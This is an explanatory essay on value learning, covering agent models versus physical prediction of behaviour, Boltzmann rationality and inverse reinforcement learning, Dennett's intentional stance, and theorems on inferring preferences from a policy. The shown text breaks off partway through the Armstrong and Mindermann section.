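# Learning What People Want: Agent Models Versus Detailed Physical Prediction of Behaviour

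## What an AI must know about people to learn what they want

Value learning means getting an AI to work out what people want, based on what they do and say, so that it can act accordingly. This requires a model of people, which can be more or less detailed. A very detailed model would treat a person's body and brain as a physical system and predict each movement. A much coarser one would describe people as having beliefs, desires and limited abilities, roughly as people describe one another. It is an open question whether the coarse model is good enough, and whether the detailed one, if anyone could build it, would help at all in learning what people want.

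Suppose a woman wants to eat a strawberry. In a physical description, light bounces off the fruit into her eye, ions cross the membranes of nerve cells, muscles in her arm shorten, and a few seconds later the strawberry is in her mouth. That description could be exact down to the molecule without mentioning that she wants anything. We could also describe her in terms of a desire (to eat the strawberry), a belief (there is one left in the fridge) and some abilities (she can open a fridge). This second description leaves out nearly everything that happens in her body, but anyone who has it can predict that she will go to the kitchen and make a fair guess at what she will do if the fridge door sticks.

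"She will go to the kitchen" is a human-scale fact, meaning one stated in the everyday vocabulary of people, things and actions rather than particles or neurons. Charlie Steiner, a physicist by training who writes independently about value learning, gives a similar example in *The AI is the model*. He wants an AI to look at a collection of atoms and see "Charlie wants to go to the gym". "Gym" and "wants" both belong to the human-scale vocabulary, since physics has no term for either.

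### Three kinds of model

A physical model predicts behaviour from the physical state of the body and brain, and has no term for what the person wants. An agent model explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and abilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting behaviour in this second way the "intentional stance". *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his account, describes the method. An observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and predicts that it will pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. Using this method does not require believing that the brain contains a separate part for each desire. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) gives a mathematical version that likewise treats a system as if it were an agent and stays agnostic about what more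 a "true" agent would need.

In an agent model, beliefs matter as much as desires. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on what can go wrong when a machine infers preferences, describe someone who walks to a café that has closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk, while one who allows for a false belief will conclude that they wanted a drink. The same problem arises when people judge an AI's work. A reviewer may praise a program because she wrongly thinks the AI tested it, and her praise is then weak evidence of what she values. For this reason, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes first modeling what the evaluator believes the AI did and then interpreting the evaluator's feedback.

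Most predictors of human behaviour now in use model neither physics nor desires. These ordinary statistical predictors are a third kind of model. A supermarket's records might show that the woman buys strawberries on most Fridays in June, and a program can extend that pattern to next Friday without representing what strawberries mean to her. Imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act as a person acts, also belongs here because, as Steinhardt and Evans note, it does not explicitly model any reward behind the person's behaviour. This classification is based on the terms that designers put into the model. Whether a large network trained only on prediction develops something like a desire among its internal variables is a separate and harder question.

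### From wants to choices, and back

Researchers need more exact versions of these ideas to compute anything about preferences. Suppose the woman finds a strawberry and a biscuit on a plate every afternoon and takes one. Over 100 afternoons, she takes the strawberry 90 times.

Her policy specifies how likely she is to take each possible action in every situation. For this plate, it gives two probabilities, something like 0.9 and 0.1. It also covers what she would do if she had a toothache, if the plate held a mango, or if a guest seemed to want the strawberry. No observer sees her act in every situation, so a record of her behaviour is only a sample from her policy.

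A reward function represents her preferences by giving each outcome a number for how good it is for her. For example, the strawberry might be worth 2 and the biscuit 1. The planner is the procedure, including any flaws, that an observer assumes she uses to get from the reward function to a policy. If the planner always chose the better option, she would eat 100 strawberries. If it chose the better option nine times in ten and the worse one by mistake otherwise, her choices would roughly match the record above.

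Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes it as inverting a behavioural model. The observer assumes a planner, then works out which rewards would have led that planner to the recorded behaviour. The planner that never slips does not fit the record, because it would have made the same choice on all 100 afternoons whichever food she preferred. If the observer assumes the planner that slips one time in ten, the record implies that she prefers strawberries. If the observer assumes a planner that mostly picks the worse option, choosing strawberries on 90 afternoons implies that she prefers biscuits, and the record alone cannot rule that planner out.

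Real problems have more than one plate. Steinhardt and Evans set out the general case, in which the observer starts with a set of states $S$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $A$, and a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Add a reward function $R$, and usually a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks rewards which come later, and the result is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. In IRL the observer has everything except $R$. Given a series of states and the actions a person took in them, and some prior opinion $P(R)$ about which reward functions are plausible, Bayes' rule yields

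$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The planner determines the last factor, the probability that a person with rewards $R$ would have done what this person did. The observer has to supply that factor.

The usual way to fill it in is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

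$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(a'))}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, including its immediate reward and any later rewards it leads to. The sum in the denominator is over all available actions, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses better options.

In the plate example, if $Q$ is 2 for the strawberry and 1 for the biscuit, and $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing the strawberry is $\exp(2)/(\exp(2)+\exp(1)) \approx 7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 73%. With $\beta = 3$ it rises to about 95%. With $\beta = 0$ it is 50% whatever the values of $Q$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches 100%, which is why *Human irrationality* (2021) calls $\beta$ the rationality constant.

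The observer can use the formula to infer from 90 strawberries in 100 choices that $\beta \times (Q_{\text{strawberry}} - Q_{\text{biscuit}}) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. A gap of 1 between the two values with $\beta = 2.2$ fits this, and so does a gap of 2.2 with $\beta = 1$. The observer therefore has to assume either $\beta$ or the gap to work out the other.

The difference between $Q$ and plain reward can matter a lot. Suppose that whatever the woman leaves on the plate today will be hers tomorrow, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Taking the strawberry first is now worth $2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$, and taking the biscuit first is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. At $\beta = 1$ she starts with the strawberry only about 52% of the time. Her tastes haven't changed, but an observer who didn't know about tomorrow would conclude that she hardly cares which she gets.

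The exponential is used partly for convenience, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) also derives it from the assumption that a person settles for a satisfactory result on average. Among all the patterns of choice that reach that average, the Boltzmann one has the highest entropy, which means that it builds in no further assumption about how the person chooses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions an alternative common in marketing research, random-utility models, in which a person's values vary at random and the person picks the option with the highest value at the time. Its larger objection is that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways. They fear losses more than they welcome equal gains, and they misjudge very small and very large probabilities. A single number for noise cannot represent these patterns. When the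 true relation between preferences and behaviour lies outside every model the observer considers, the problem is called misspecification.

### Predicting people, knowing what they prefer, and acting well for them

A model of people might have to predict what they do, infer what they prefer, or guide good action in situations nobody has yet faced. It can do one of these well and fail at another.

Prediction is the easiest to check, because we can observe whether the woman takes the strawberry. A perfect physical model would predict this by definition, and a statistical predictor may do so well enough for most purposes.

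Preferences are harder to learn, because nobody observes a reward function directly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days, but it is close to worthless as an account of what they want. An AI that acted on it would give them more boring tasks. Conversely, someone may know that a friend wants to give up smoking and still be bad at guessing on which evenings she will smoke.

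Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes in *What is ambitious value learning?* between imitating people, which at best matches human performance, and learning what they care about, so that an AI can do better by them than they could have done themselves. Doing better tends to involve situations in which the AI has not observed them. Suppose the AI could offer the woman a device that produces the taste of a strawberry without the strawberry. The taste and the fruit came together on all 100 afternoons, so the 2 in her reward function could be the reward for either. The AI could predict exactly that she would press the device's button and still not know whether to offer it to her.

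The same gap appears with moral questions. In *Value learning for moral essentialists*, Steiner points out that an AI that learned only the rules people now follow could go out of date. He would rather have it acquire the intuitions and dispositions behind people's moral judgements, so that the same AI, sent back to the 1700s, might become an abolitionist. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the difficulty the "value generalization problem" and proposes that machines infer a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner says an AI must at least be able to predict which actions will satisfy human values well. This means predicting how good an outcome would be by people's own standards, which a forecast of their movements does not obviously include.

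### Where the question comes from

Steiner posed roughly this question in a series of short posts on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He asked how to get an AI to think about people the way people do, when its own best predictions might come from a quite different picture of the world, and called this the problem of an "artificial intentional stance". In *Humans aren't agents* (March 2019), he denied that there is one true reading of human behaviour in terms of desires, and suggested that an AI might have to learn from people how they model each other. The physical alternative came up in the comments, as a "detailed microscopic model" that reproduces human behaviour without any intentional stance.

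The answer matters a good deal to researchers who worry about very capable AI. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a deliberately extreme version of the bad case, in which AI systems have internal concepts so alien that no human concept translates into them reliably. An instruction to give people what they want would then not correspond to anything in the AI's concepts.

This matters more immediately to companies that train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns from the comparisons to give each answer a numerical reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard assumption that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\text{logistic}(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$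 are the rewards. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, as in the example of the strawberry and the biscuit. Developers typically fix $\beta$ at one value for every person and every comparison, which in effect treats all human error as uniform noise. Chatbot training therefore already uses a very simple agent model. Recommender systems often use a cruder one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers in that field assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one the user finds most rewarding.

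Psychologists also use the formula to study $\beta$ itself, which *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats as an index of how consistently a particular person decides.

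## Philosophical arguments: would a perfect physical prediction reveal what someone wants?

A perfect physical model of the woman with the strawberries would predict her choice from every plate, including plates nobody has offered her, so it would give an observer her whole policy. Philosophers disagree about whether the observer could also learn from it what she wants, because they disagree about what a want is. If a want is a state of her brain, a detailed enough model ought to contain it somewhere, but if it is a pattern in what she does, an observer could know the position of every atom in her body without ever noticing it.

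### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defends a version of the pattern view. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of and what is acting on it. A cook does this, roughly, when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though they would need physics if someone filled it with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, we assume that the thing is more or less rational.

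Assuming that people are rational lets the observer fill in beliefs and desires that she can't see. Dennett's default is that people know the relevant truths their experience has exposed them to, and want things like food, comfort and the absence of pain. A false belief or a self-destructive desire needs a special explanation. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the facts require. Dennett sets aside the question of how far to revise and in which direction, but a value learner has to answer it.

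He is also wary of treating people's words as exact reports of what they want. Someone who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette has had to ask for something more specific than she had in mind. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked by the waiter how many she wants. She could name a number, and might even come to care about getting it, but her desire didn't include a number before the waiter asked, so on this view a perfect brain scan taken beforehand would not have found one.

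The intentional stance can be applied even to a lectern. We could treat a lectern as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays where it is. Dennett argues that this prediction is worthless because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit. With people, the intentional stance gives predictions that we could not get in any other practical way.

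That answer seems to imply that whether someone has beliefs depends on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can calculate human behaviour from particle physics, including the closing value of the Dow Jones days in advance. They need the intentional stance for people no more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. Does it follow that, from the Martians' point of view, people have no beliefs or desires?

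Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something real, and he illustrates this with a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, calls the caller "dear", asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The Earthling, overhearing this, predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction. To a Martian with no notion of beliefs and desires, the Earthling's success would look like magic.

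The Martian predicts every movement correctly but cannot tell which movements matter. In another of Dennett's examples, a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martian predicts the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. A different broker with a different voice could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a regularity that supports many predictions.

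A member of the audience at Oxford objected to the contest on the grounds that the Martian could include the Earthling in its calculations, and then the Earthling's prediction would not surprise it. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a machine so cut off from the relevant events had produced a true sentence about them. A later objection is that this bafflement has little to do with minds. Suppose an Earthling looks at a slope, sees nothing that could stop a rolling rock, and predicts that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate forward from exact positions would find that just as baffling. I think this objection succeeds, and that the contest shows that coarse descriptions are valuable but not that beliefs and desires are a special case.

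Dennett raises a further flaw. A Martian who makes a bet with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as having beliefs. Dennett concludes that the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire and have merely failed to apply them to people. An AI with a perfect physical model could be in the same position. It could simulate the stockbroker's morning again with different voices and fingers and find that the order goes through each time. But it would have to decide which runs count as the same order, and the laws of physics don't determine that.

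### Patterns with noise in them

People are forgetful and inconsistent, so any pattern in their behaviour has exceptions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a pattern can be real despite exceptions, and illustrates this with six small pictures, each made of ten rows of 90 dots. A program printed every row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which makes five black bars, and flipped the colour of some dots at random. It flipped about 1% in the cleanest picture and 50% in the worst, where nobody can see any bars.

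His test for a pattern comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Listing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a shorter description would let someone rebuild the picture exactly, the picture contains a pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. One way to write such a description is to state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett doesn't calculate the savings, but a standard formula from information theory does. If each dot flips with probability $p$, the exceptions take on average about

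$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

bits. This comes to 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10%, 730 at 25% and 900 at 50%, where the rule saves nothing. So a rule that gets a quarter of the dots wrong can still be worth having. "She prefers strawberries" is a rule of this sort, with exceptions on ten afternoons in a hundred.

Philosophers have since tried to make the test more precise. Martínez and a co-author at the University of Barcelona derive a version from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another. A more sceptical reply is that any set of data can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, so if one of these patterns is real, all of them are. If so, compression alone would be a poor guide to which pattern an AI should treat as what someone wants.

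Dennett accepts that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. He imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the plain bar rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and allows for only 5%. Brown says his pattern is the real one, while Jones points out that Brown's takes far more work to calculate and that he is getting just as rich by betting faster. Both patterns are real by the compression test, and which one to use depends on how much money errors lose and how much work the calculation takes.

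The same trade-off appears in mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. At each tick, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, stays as it was if exactly two were, and is otherwise off. Nothing is hidden, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid's future perfectly. In principle, a computer built from roughly ten trillion cells on the grid could play chess. An observer who recognises the game can work out the likely next move in her head. An observer who has only the rule must compute a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, and although she will predict the cells correctly, she may not know that the computer was playing chess.

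Whether examining the brain would settle what a person wants depends on what produces the pattern in their behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are something like sentences written in the brain. If so, a detailed physical model would contain the clean pattern, and the noise would come from errors of performance and observation. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs, at least in serious work. Dennett thinks there is not yet enough evidence for either view. He thinks many small processes could together produce roughly rational behaviour without the brain containing a clean version of the pattern, much as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles without containing a statement of them.

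If a person has no definite set of beliefs and desires for an interpretation to match, two good interpretations of that person can conflict. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have interpreted a woman called Ella equally well over the years. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better, but he has also been wrong about her before, and over the long run neither observer may be able to improve by learning from the other's successes. Physical evidence from her last moments would have favoured Brown, but an observer who relies on it is no longer taking the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires.

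Some interpretations are still plainly wrong, such as one that requires Ella to have mistaken the bullets for chocolates in foil. In *True Believers*, Dennett called the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being "practically negligible", comparing it to the way a longer coded message leaves less room for a second solution. By 1991 he regarded such interpretations as a genuine possibility. This is a problem for an AI, because two models with the same overall accuracy could disagree about the one decision that matters most.

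### Steiner's thermostat

Steiner's argument against a single true reading of human desires begins with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor, one dial and one switch for the furnace. In an ordinary house, it behaves as if it wants the house to be at the temperature on the dial. If someone blocks the vents that lead upstairs, the thermostat does nothing about it, and behaves as if it only ever wanted the downstairs to be warm.

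An observer can revise the model to cover both houses, and then again for stranger conditions. Each revision lets the model predict more but makes it look less like a model of an agent. Eventually the model becomes something like "it wants to raise the output signal when the sensor voltage is below the dial voltage". The word "wants" then adds nothing, and the observer may as well use physics.

Steiner thinks the same happens with people. In the environment of his distant ancestors, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are within reach, he eats those instead, so an observer who wants one model for both situations has to model him as wanting things that taste good. If someone pumps heroin into his brain, he will act like someone who wants more heroin, and an observer will predict this better from anatomy and chemistry than from his tastes. He denies that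 his true values are found at any of these levels. The fruit model was useful within its domain of validity, the range of situations in which an observer can rely on it, but that range doesn't include situations where Doritos are available.

An observer doesn't have to follow this series, however. They could keep the original desire and add a flaw instead, by assuming that Steiner wants to be well nourished but is now misled by his sense of taste, which used to be a decent guide to nourishment. This explains the Doritos and still describes an agent. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, it changes the planner but not the reward function. Steiner's argument does show that an observer can't determine from his eating which revision to make. An AI would hide the Doritos under the flawed-planner reading and buy more under the taste reading.

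The thermostat is also an unusually easy case. Dennett uses one too, and observes that the same mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so it can hardly have beliefs about heat. But suppose the thermostat could also see people shivering, understand complaints, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and shop around for fuel. As it gained these abilities, fewer interpretations of its workings would fit, until in practice only one did. Such a machine might well unblock the vents. People are much more like this machine than like a simple thermostat, which limits how much the simple thermostat can show about them. Heroin remains a problem because it changes the machinery that the interpretation relied on.

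In the comments on *Humans aren't agents*, one reader argued that people can't be treated as just complicated thermostats. People write books about control theory, the mathematics of devices such as thermostats, and a crowd that merely reacted to stimuli would never do so. The reader also argued that a model able to predict people modelling each other must attribute wants to at least some of them. Steiner raised the possibility of a detailed microscopic model that would predict the books without attributing wants to anyone. The reader granted that this could work with enough computing power, but argued that in practice a human can't use physics to predict that humans will invent physics. The reader allowed that an AI might not need the intentional stance.

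Steiner then suggested a simpler counterexample. In a psychological model, several parts might together fill the role that wants have in an agent model, reinforcing each other in some contexts and conflicting in others. The model could predict everything people say about wanting, even though no part of it would represent a want. The reader replied with an example about the chess champion Garry Kasparov. An observer who plays worse than Kasparov can't predict his moves, but one who knows that he wants to win, and how good he is, can predict that he will beat a random opponent. To predict this from a model of the parts of Kasparov's mind, the observer would need to play as well as he does. The reader noted that Kasparov's past results would also support the prediction. So the reader has a good argument that agent models are useful, but not that every successful model must contain one.

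The same reader also worried that Steiner couldn't call an AI design "bad" without relying on what people want. Steiner agreed that people want things in the ordinary sense, and denied only that there is a unique function from a person's physical state to what they want. The reader came to agree at least partly, doubting that anyone could infer such wants from a physical state without much more psychology or philosophy. Someone else objected that people, unlike thermostats, can introspect on their desires, so a good model of those desires has to include the introspection. Steiner mostly agreed, but thought introspection was better at producing talk than at producing a numerical ranking of outcomes.

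### Putting one agent into a physical world

Steiner thinks a designer who accepts all this still can't solve the problem by telling the AI to treat people as agents. Under this proposal, the AI builds whatever model predicts the world best, which Steiner calls its "native ontology", and the designer adds a rule that one object in that model, the woman, has desires. If she wants to eat a strawberry, the rule lets the AI attribute a desire to her, but in his view it can't specify what she wants, because "eat" and "strawberry" are also human-scale terms and a model made of particles has neither.

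People understand a strawberry partly through what they can do with it. The psychologist James J. Gibson called these possibilities for action "affordances". Most people see a door as something to open and lock, while an experienced thief sees a way past it. *The AI is the model* makes the point with an older idea, the "umwelt". The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used this term for the world as an organism models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and mammals, which it detects by smell and warmth. According to Steiner, an AI must model the woman's whole umwelt before it can represent even one of her desires.

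*The AI is the model* allows that an AI with a complete understanding of people might be able to translate her desires into physics instead. The translation would have to score entire histories of the world, because people care about how long things last and how they change, and it would be far too large to build or use. The strawberry argument is therefore about practical difficulty. It also has less force against an AI that learns from human writing, which already uses the concepts "eat" and "strawberry". Steiner wondered about asking GPT-2, an early language model, what the human wants. But an AI that can talk about strawberries in human terms might use some other description when it plans, and he insists that the model of human wants has to connect to the planning.

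He finds a related problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats value learning as a game between a person and a machine. Both players try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. CIRL assumes that an agent produces the behaviour the machine observes, but strictly speaking, the whole universe produces the machine's inputs. Steiner says that if the machine can model only a small part of the universe, nothing guarantees that this part will correspond to a person.

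Suppose the woman answers the machine's questions by pressing a button. Her tastes affect the answers, but so do the advertisement she saw at lunch and the colleague who sometimes answers for her. A machine that looks for whatever best explains the presses might treat the woman, the advertiser and the colleague as a single agent, and then try to satisfy the preferences it infers for that agent. A designer can prevent this by specifying in advance which part of the world is the human player, as CIRL does. Steiner is concerned about a machine capable enough to model much more than the designer specified. It would need to find human-sized agents in its own larger model and then play the game with them. He argues that this could go wrong, but has no example of it happening in a machine.

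Steiner doubts that training a model to predict people would produce a good model of them. The AI's native ontology is by definition its best predictor. The model of people as agents is supposed to be different, so training it only for predictive accuracy will pull it towards the native ontology and away from beliefs and desires.

Dennett's example of the gamblers suggests a remedy, rewarding economy as well as accuracy. An AI with limited computing power might then come to model people in terms of beliefs and desires for the same reason that people did. Steiner is sceptical of this too. Economy may explain why people use the intentional stance, but it doesn't pick out a unique version of it, since the psychological theories that people apply to each other have changed over history. An AI could find an efficient model of people that no person would recognise. He therefore wants an AI to learn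 from people how they model each other, and he later explored using a measure of competence to rank agent models. He tests neither the remedy nor the objection in his posts, but experiments could investigate how strongly economy favours the human version.

### Trusting an agent model in new conditions

Rohin Shah raised a more general difficulty in a discussion of what it means to call an AI system an agent. If an agent is just whatever the intentional stance predicts reliably, the evidence of that reliability comes from situations that observers have already seen. Arguments about AI risk concern new situations, in which a system might do something that leads to human extinction. Shah asks why anyone should expect the intentional stance to keep working there, and he wants some further basis for the prediction, such as details of how the system works or an analysis of what its training tends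 to produce.

One reply in that discussion was that an observer using the intentional stance can set a stricter standard and accept only attributions of belief and desire that carry over to new conditions. To find these, the observer would need assumptions about the architecture of the mind in question, which would add to the intentional stance rather than replace it. This seems right, but accepting it also means granting most of what Shah was asking for, because past predictive success alone would no longer justify an attribution.

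Shah was discussing AI systems, but his objection also applies to people. If a model has predicted the woman's lunches for ten years, that is no particular reason to trust it about what she would want in a world that an AI had redesigned for her. Physical knowledge might help an agent model here without replacing it. Someone who knows what heroin does to the brain has a reason, before seeing any behaviour, to stop treating the addict's actions as a guide to what he values. That knowledge is a warning that the agent model has reached the limits of where it is valid, though it doesn't show what he does value.

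### Do goals depend on the observer?

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* treats these questions mathematically. It starts with a theorist who knows a system's entire policy, which is what a perfect physical model of the woman would provide. The theorist looks for an environment the system might believe it is in, paired with a goal it might have there. The goal is always to make some success event happen at least once. A pair is a permissible reading if the system's policy maximises the probability of success in that environment. The theorist ignores the real environment because the system could be mistaken about it.

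Every system has at least one permissible reading, because every policy is optimal for a goal that is certain to be achieved whatever the system does. A policy can be the only optimal one for some reading exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. To construct such a reading for a deterministic policy, the theorist supposes that the system believes any departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so are the policies in it.

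The paper proves that, as with the lectern, any behaviour can be explained by suitably chosen beliefs and desires. A woman who always takes the strawberry may like strawberries. Or she may believe that taking anything else, even once, would permanently deprive her of something unrelated that she wants. Both explanations fit what she would do in every situation, so predicting more of her behaviour couldn't tell us which is right. The paper presents this result as a challenge to detecting agents from behaviour alone.

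Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. In an everyday version of an example from *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a woman needs one box of strawberries for a party and has ordered it online. Nine in ten orders go through, but the shop sends no confirmation. If the order failed, only the market has strawberries left. If it went through, only the supermarket does, and she could buy a second box there. She goes to the market. An observer who supposes that she wants as many boxes as possible will wrongly infer that she thinks the order failed. She actually thinks it probably succeeded, but she goes to the market because she needs to buy a box only if it failed.

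These results are weaker evidence against value learning than they may appear, because they let the theorist choose any beliefs. Hardly anyone would explain the woman's lunch by a belief that biscuits bring ruin. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* acknowledges that it cannot rank one reading as better or more natural than another, and that it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. It suggests that limits on memory and reasoning might provide a way to rank readings. Such limits already change one of the results, because a driver who can't remember whether he has passed a junction may do best by choosing at random whether to turn.

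Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure they criticise, by MacDermott and colleagues, scores a system by how well its decisions can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. In the standard example, a mouse is in a maze with some cheese. It scores high if it keeps moving towards the cheese and low if it wanders at random. But without the cheese, every route serves the goal equally well, so a mouse that is desperate for cheese scores the same as one that doesn't care.

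Even with cheese in the maze, it is unclear which goal to test. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat now or secure the cheese for later. A second mouse makes the problem harder, because each mouse's best move depends on its model of the other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that exact calculations of this kind quickly become intractable.

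A perfect physical model would deal with some of these cases. We could use it to simulate putting the cheese back, swapping it for other food, or feeding the mouse first, and see whether the mouse still runs to it. Many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about granularity are about what the mouse would do, and those have answers. But like the theorist who knows the whole policy, we would still have to choose how to describe what the mouse wants once we had all those answers.

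They also doubt that looking inside a system would help. The same goal can have very different physical forms in different systems, or even within one. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese while representing only something yellow, and a therapist may tell a client that she really wants recognition. If the therapist is right, a complete model of the client's brain might contain no state that stands for recognition, and the observer would have to know about her life and the people in it.

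Rajcic and Søgaard also report a small experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for a claim about goals in general, because both tasks were to sort artificial data points and differed only in how those points were distributed, so none of the networks had a goal in the sense that a mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might also reflect the classifiers they used.

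Their main conclusion is that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a modelling framework fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. Dennett could accept nearly all of this. In his view, an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter. An AI can therefore be wrong about how well a model fits a person. Cases like Ella's are harder, because two models fit equally well but imply different actions. Dennett thinks the observer's practical purposes should determine which to use. When the observer is an AI that is supposed to act for the person, somebody still has to decide whose purposes those should be.

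## Theorems: what a record of behaviour can and cannot establish about preferences

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed the "easy goal inference problem", in which an AI has unlimited computing power and knows a person's whole policy, given as a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is easy only compared with the real problem, in which the AI has limited computing power and a small sample of the person's behaviour. Christiano still thought the easy version was wide open, and expected it to be hard even when the person makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

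The table includes everything the person would say. If the woman with the strawberries would describe her tastes one way when asked today and another way after a week's thought, the table contains both answers. The AI therefore has all possible behavioural evidence, and any remaining difficulty is in inferring preferences from behaviour.

### Why the model of mistakes matters so much

An AI with this table could imitate the woman perfectly, bad choices included, and greater accuracy could not improve on that. To do better for her than she does for herself, the AI has to treat some of her behaviour as mistaken and depart from it. The planner it assumes determines which behaviour counts as mistaken, so Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair".

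One of his readers gave an example. Someone has to say whether a far-off digit of pi is even, will lose a foot if the answer is wrong, and gets it wrong. Two AIs could have predicted this answer equally well. One assumes that people always choose the best action, so it will conclude that this person likes losing a foot when asked about mathematics. The other allows for limited computing power, so it will conclude that the person couldn't work out the digit.

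Researchers mostly use simple error models, such as the Boltzmann formula. Christiano thought these could work for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, where people behave more or less rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions result from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it may well be reproductive success, which is not what a value learner is meant to learn. He doubted that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. Ordinary machine learning doesn't help much, because it selects models for accuracy, and an accurate model reproduces both good and bad decisions.

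Another reader objected that, to avoid catastrophe, an AI might not need to understand every human mistake, only a few human limitations that bear on catastrophic actions. That would make the problem smaller, but the AI would still need an error model for those limitations. Christiano preferred to use a person's policy to guide a process of deliberation, without inferring the preferences behind the policy. This avoids a full catalogue of mistakes, but somebody still has to decide which deliberation to trust.

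### One policy, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this difficulty as a theorem. They assume that the observer already knows a person's entire policy $\pi$ and how the world responds to each action, so further observation would add no information. The observer wants to explain the policy by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function with values between $-1$ and $1$, and $p$ is a planner, which maps any reward function to a policy. The pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

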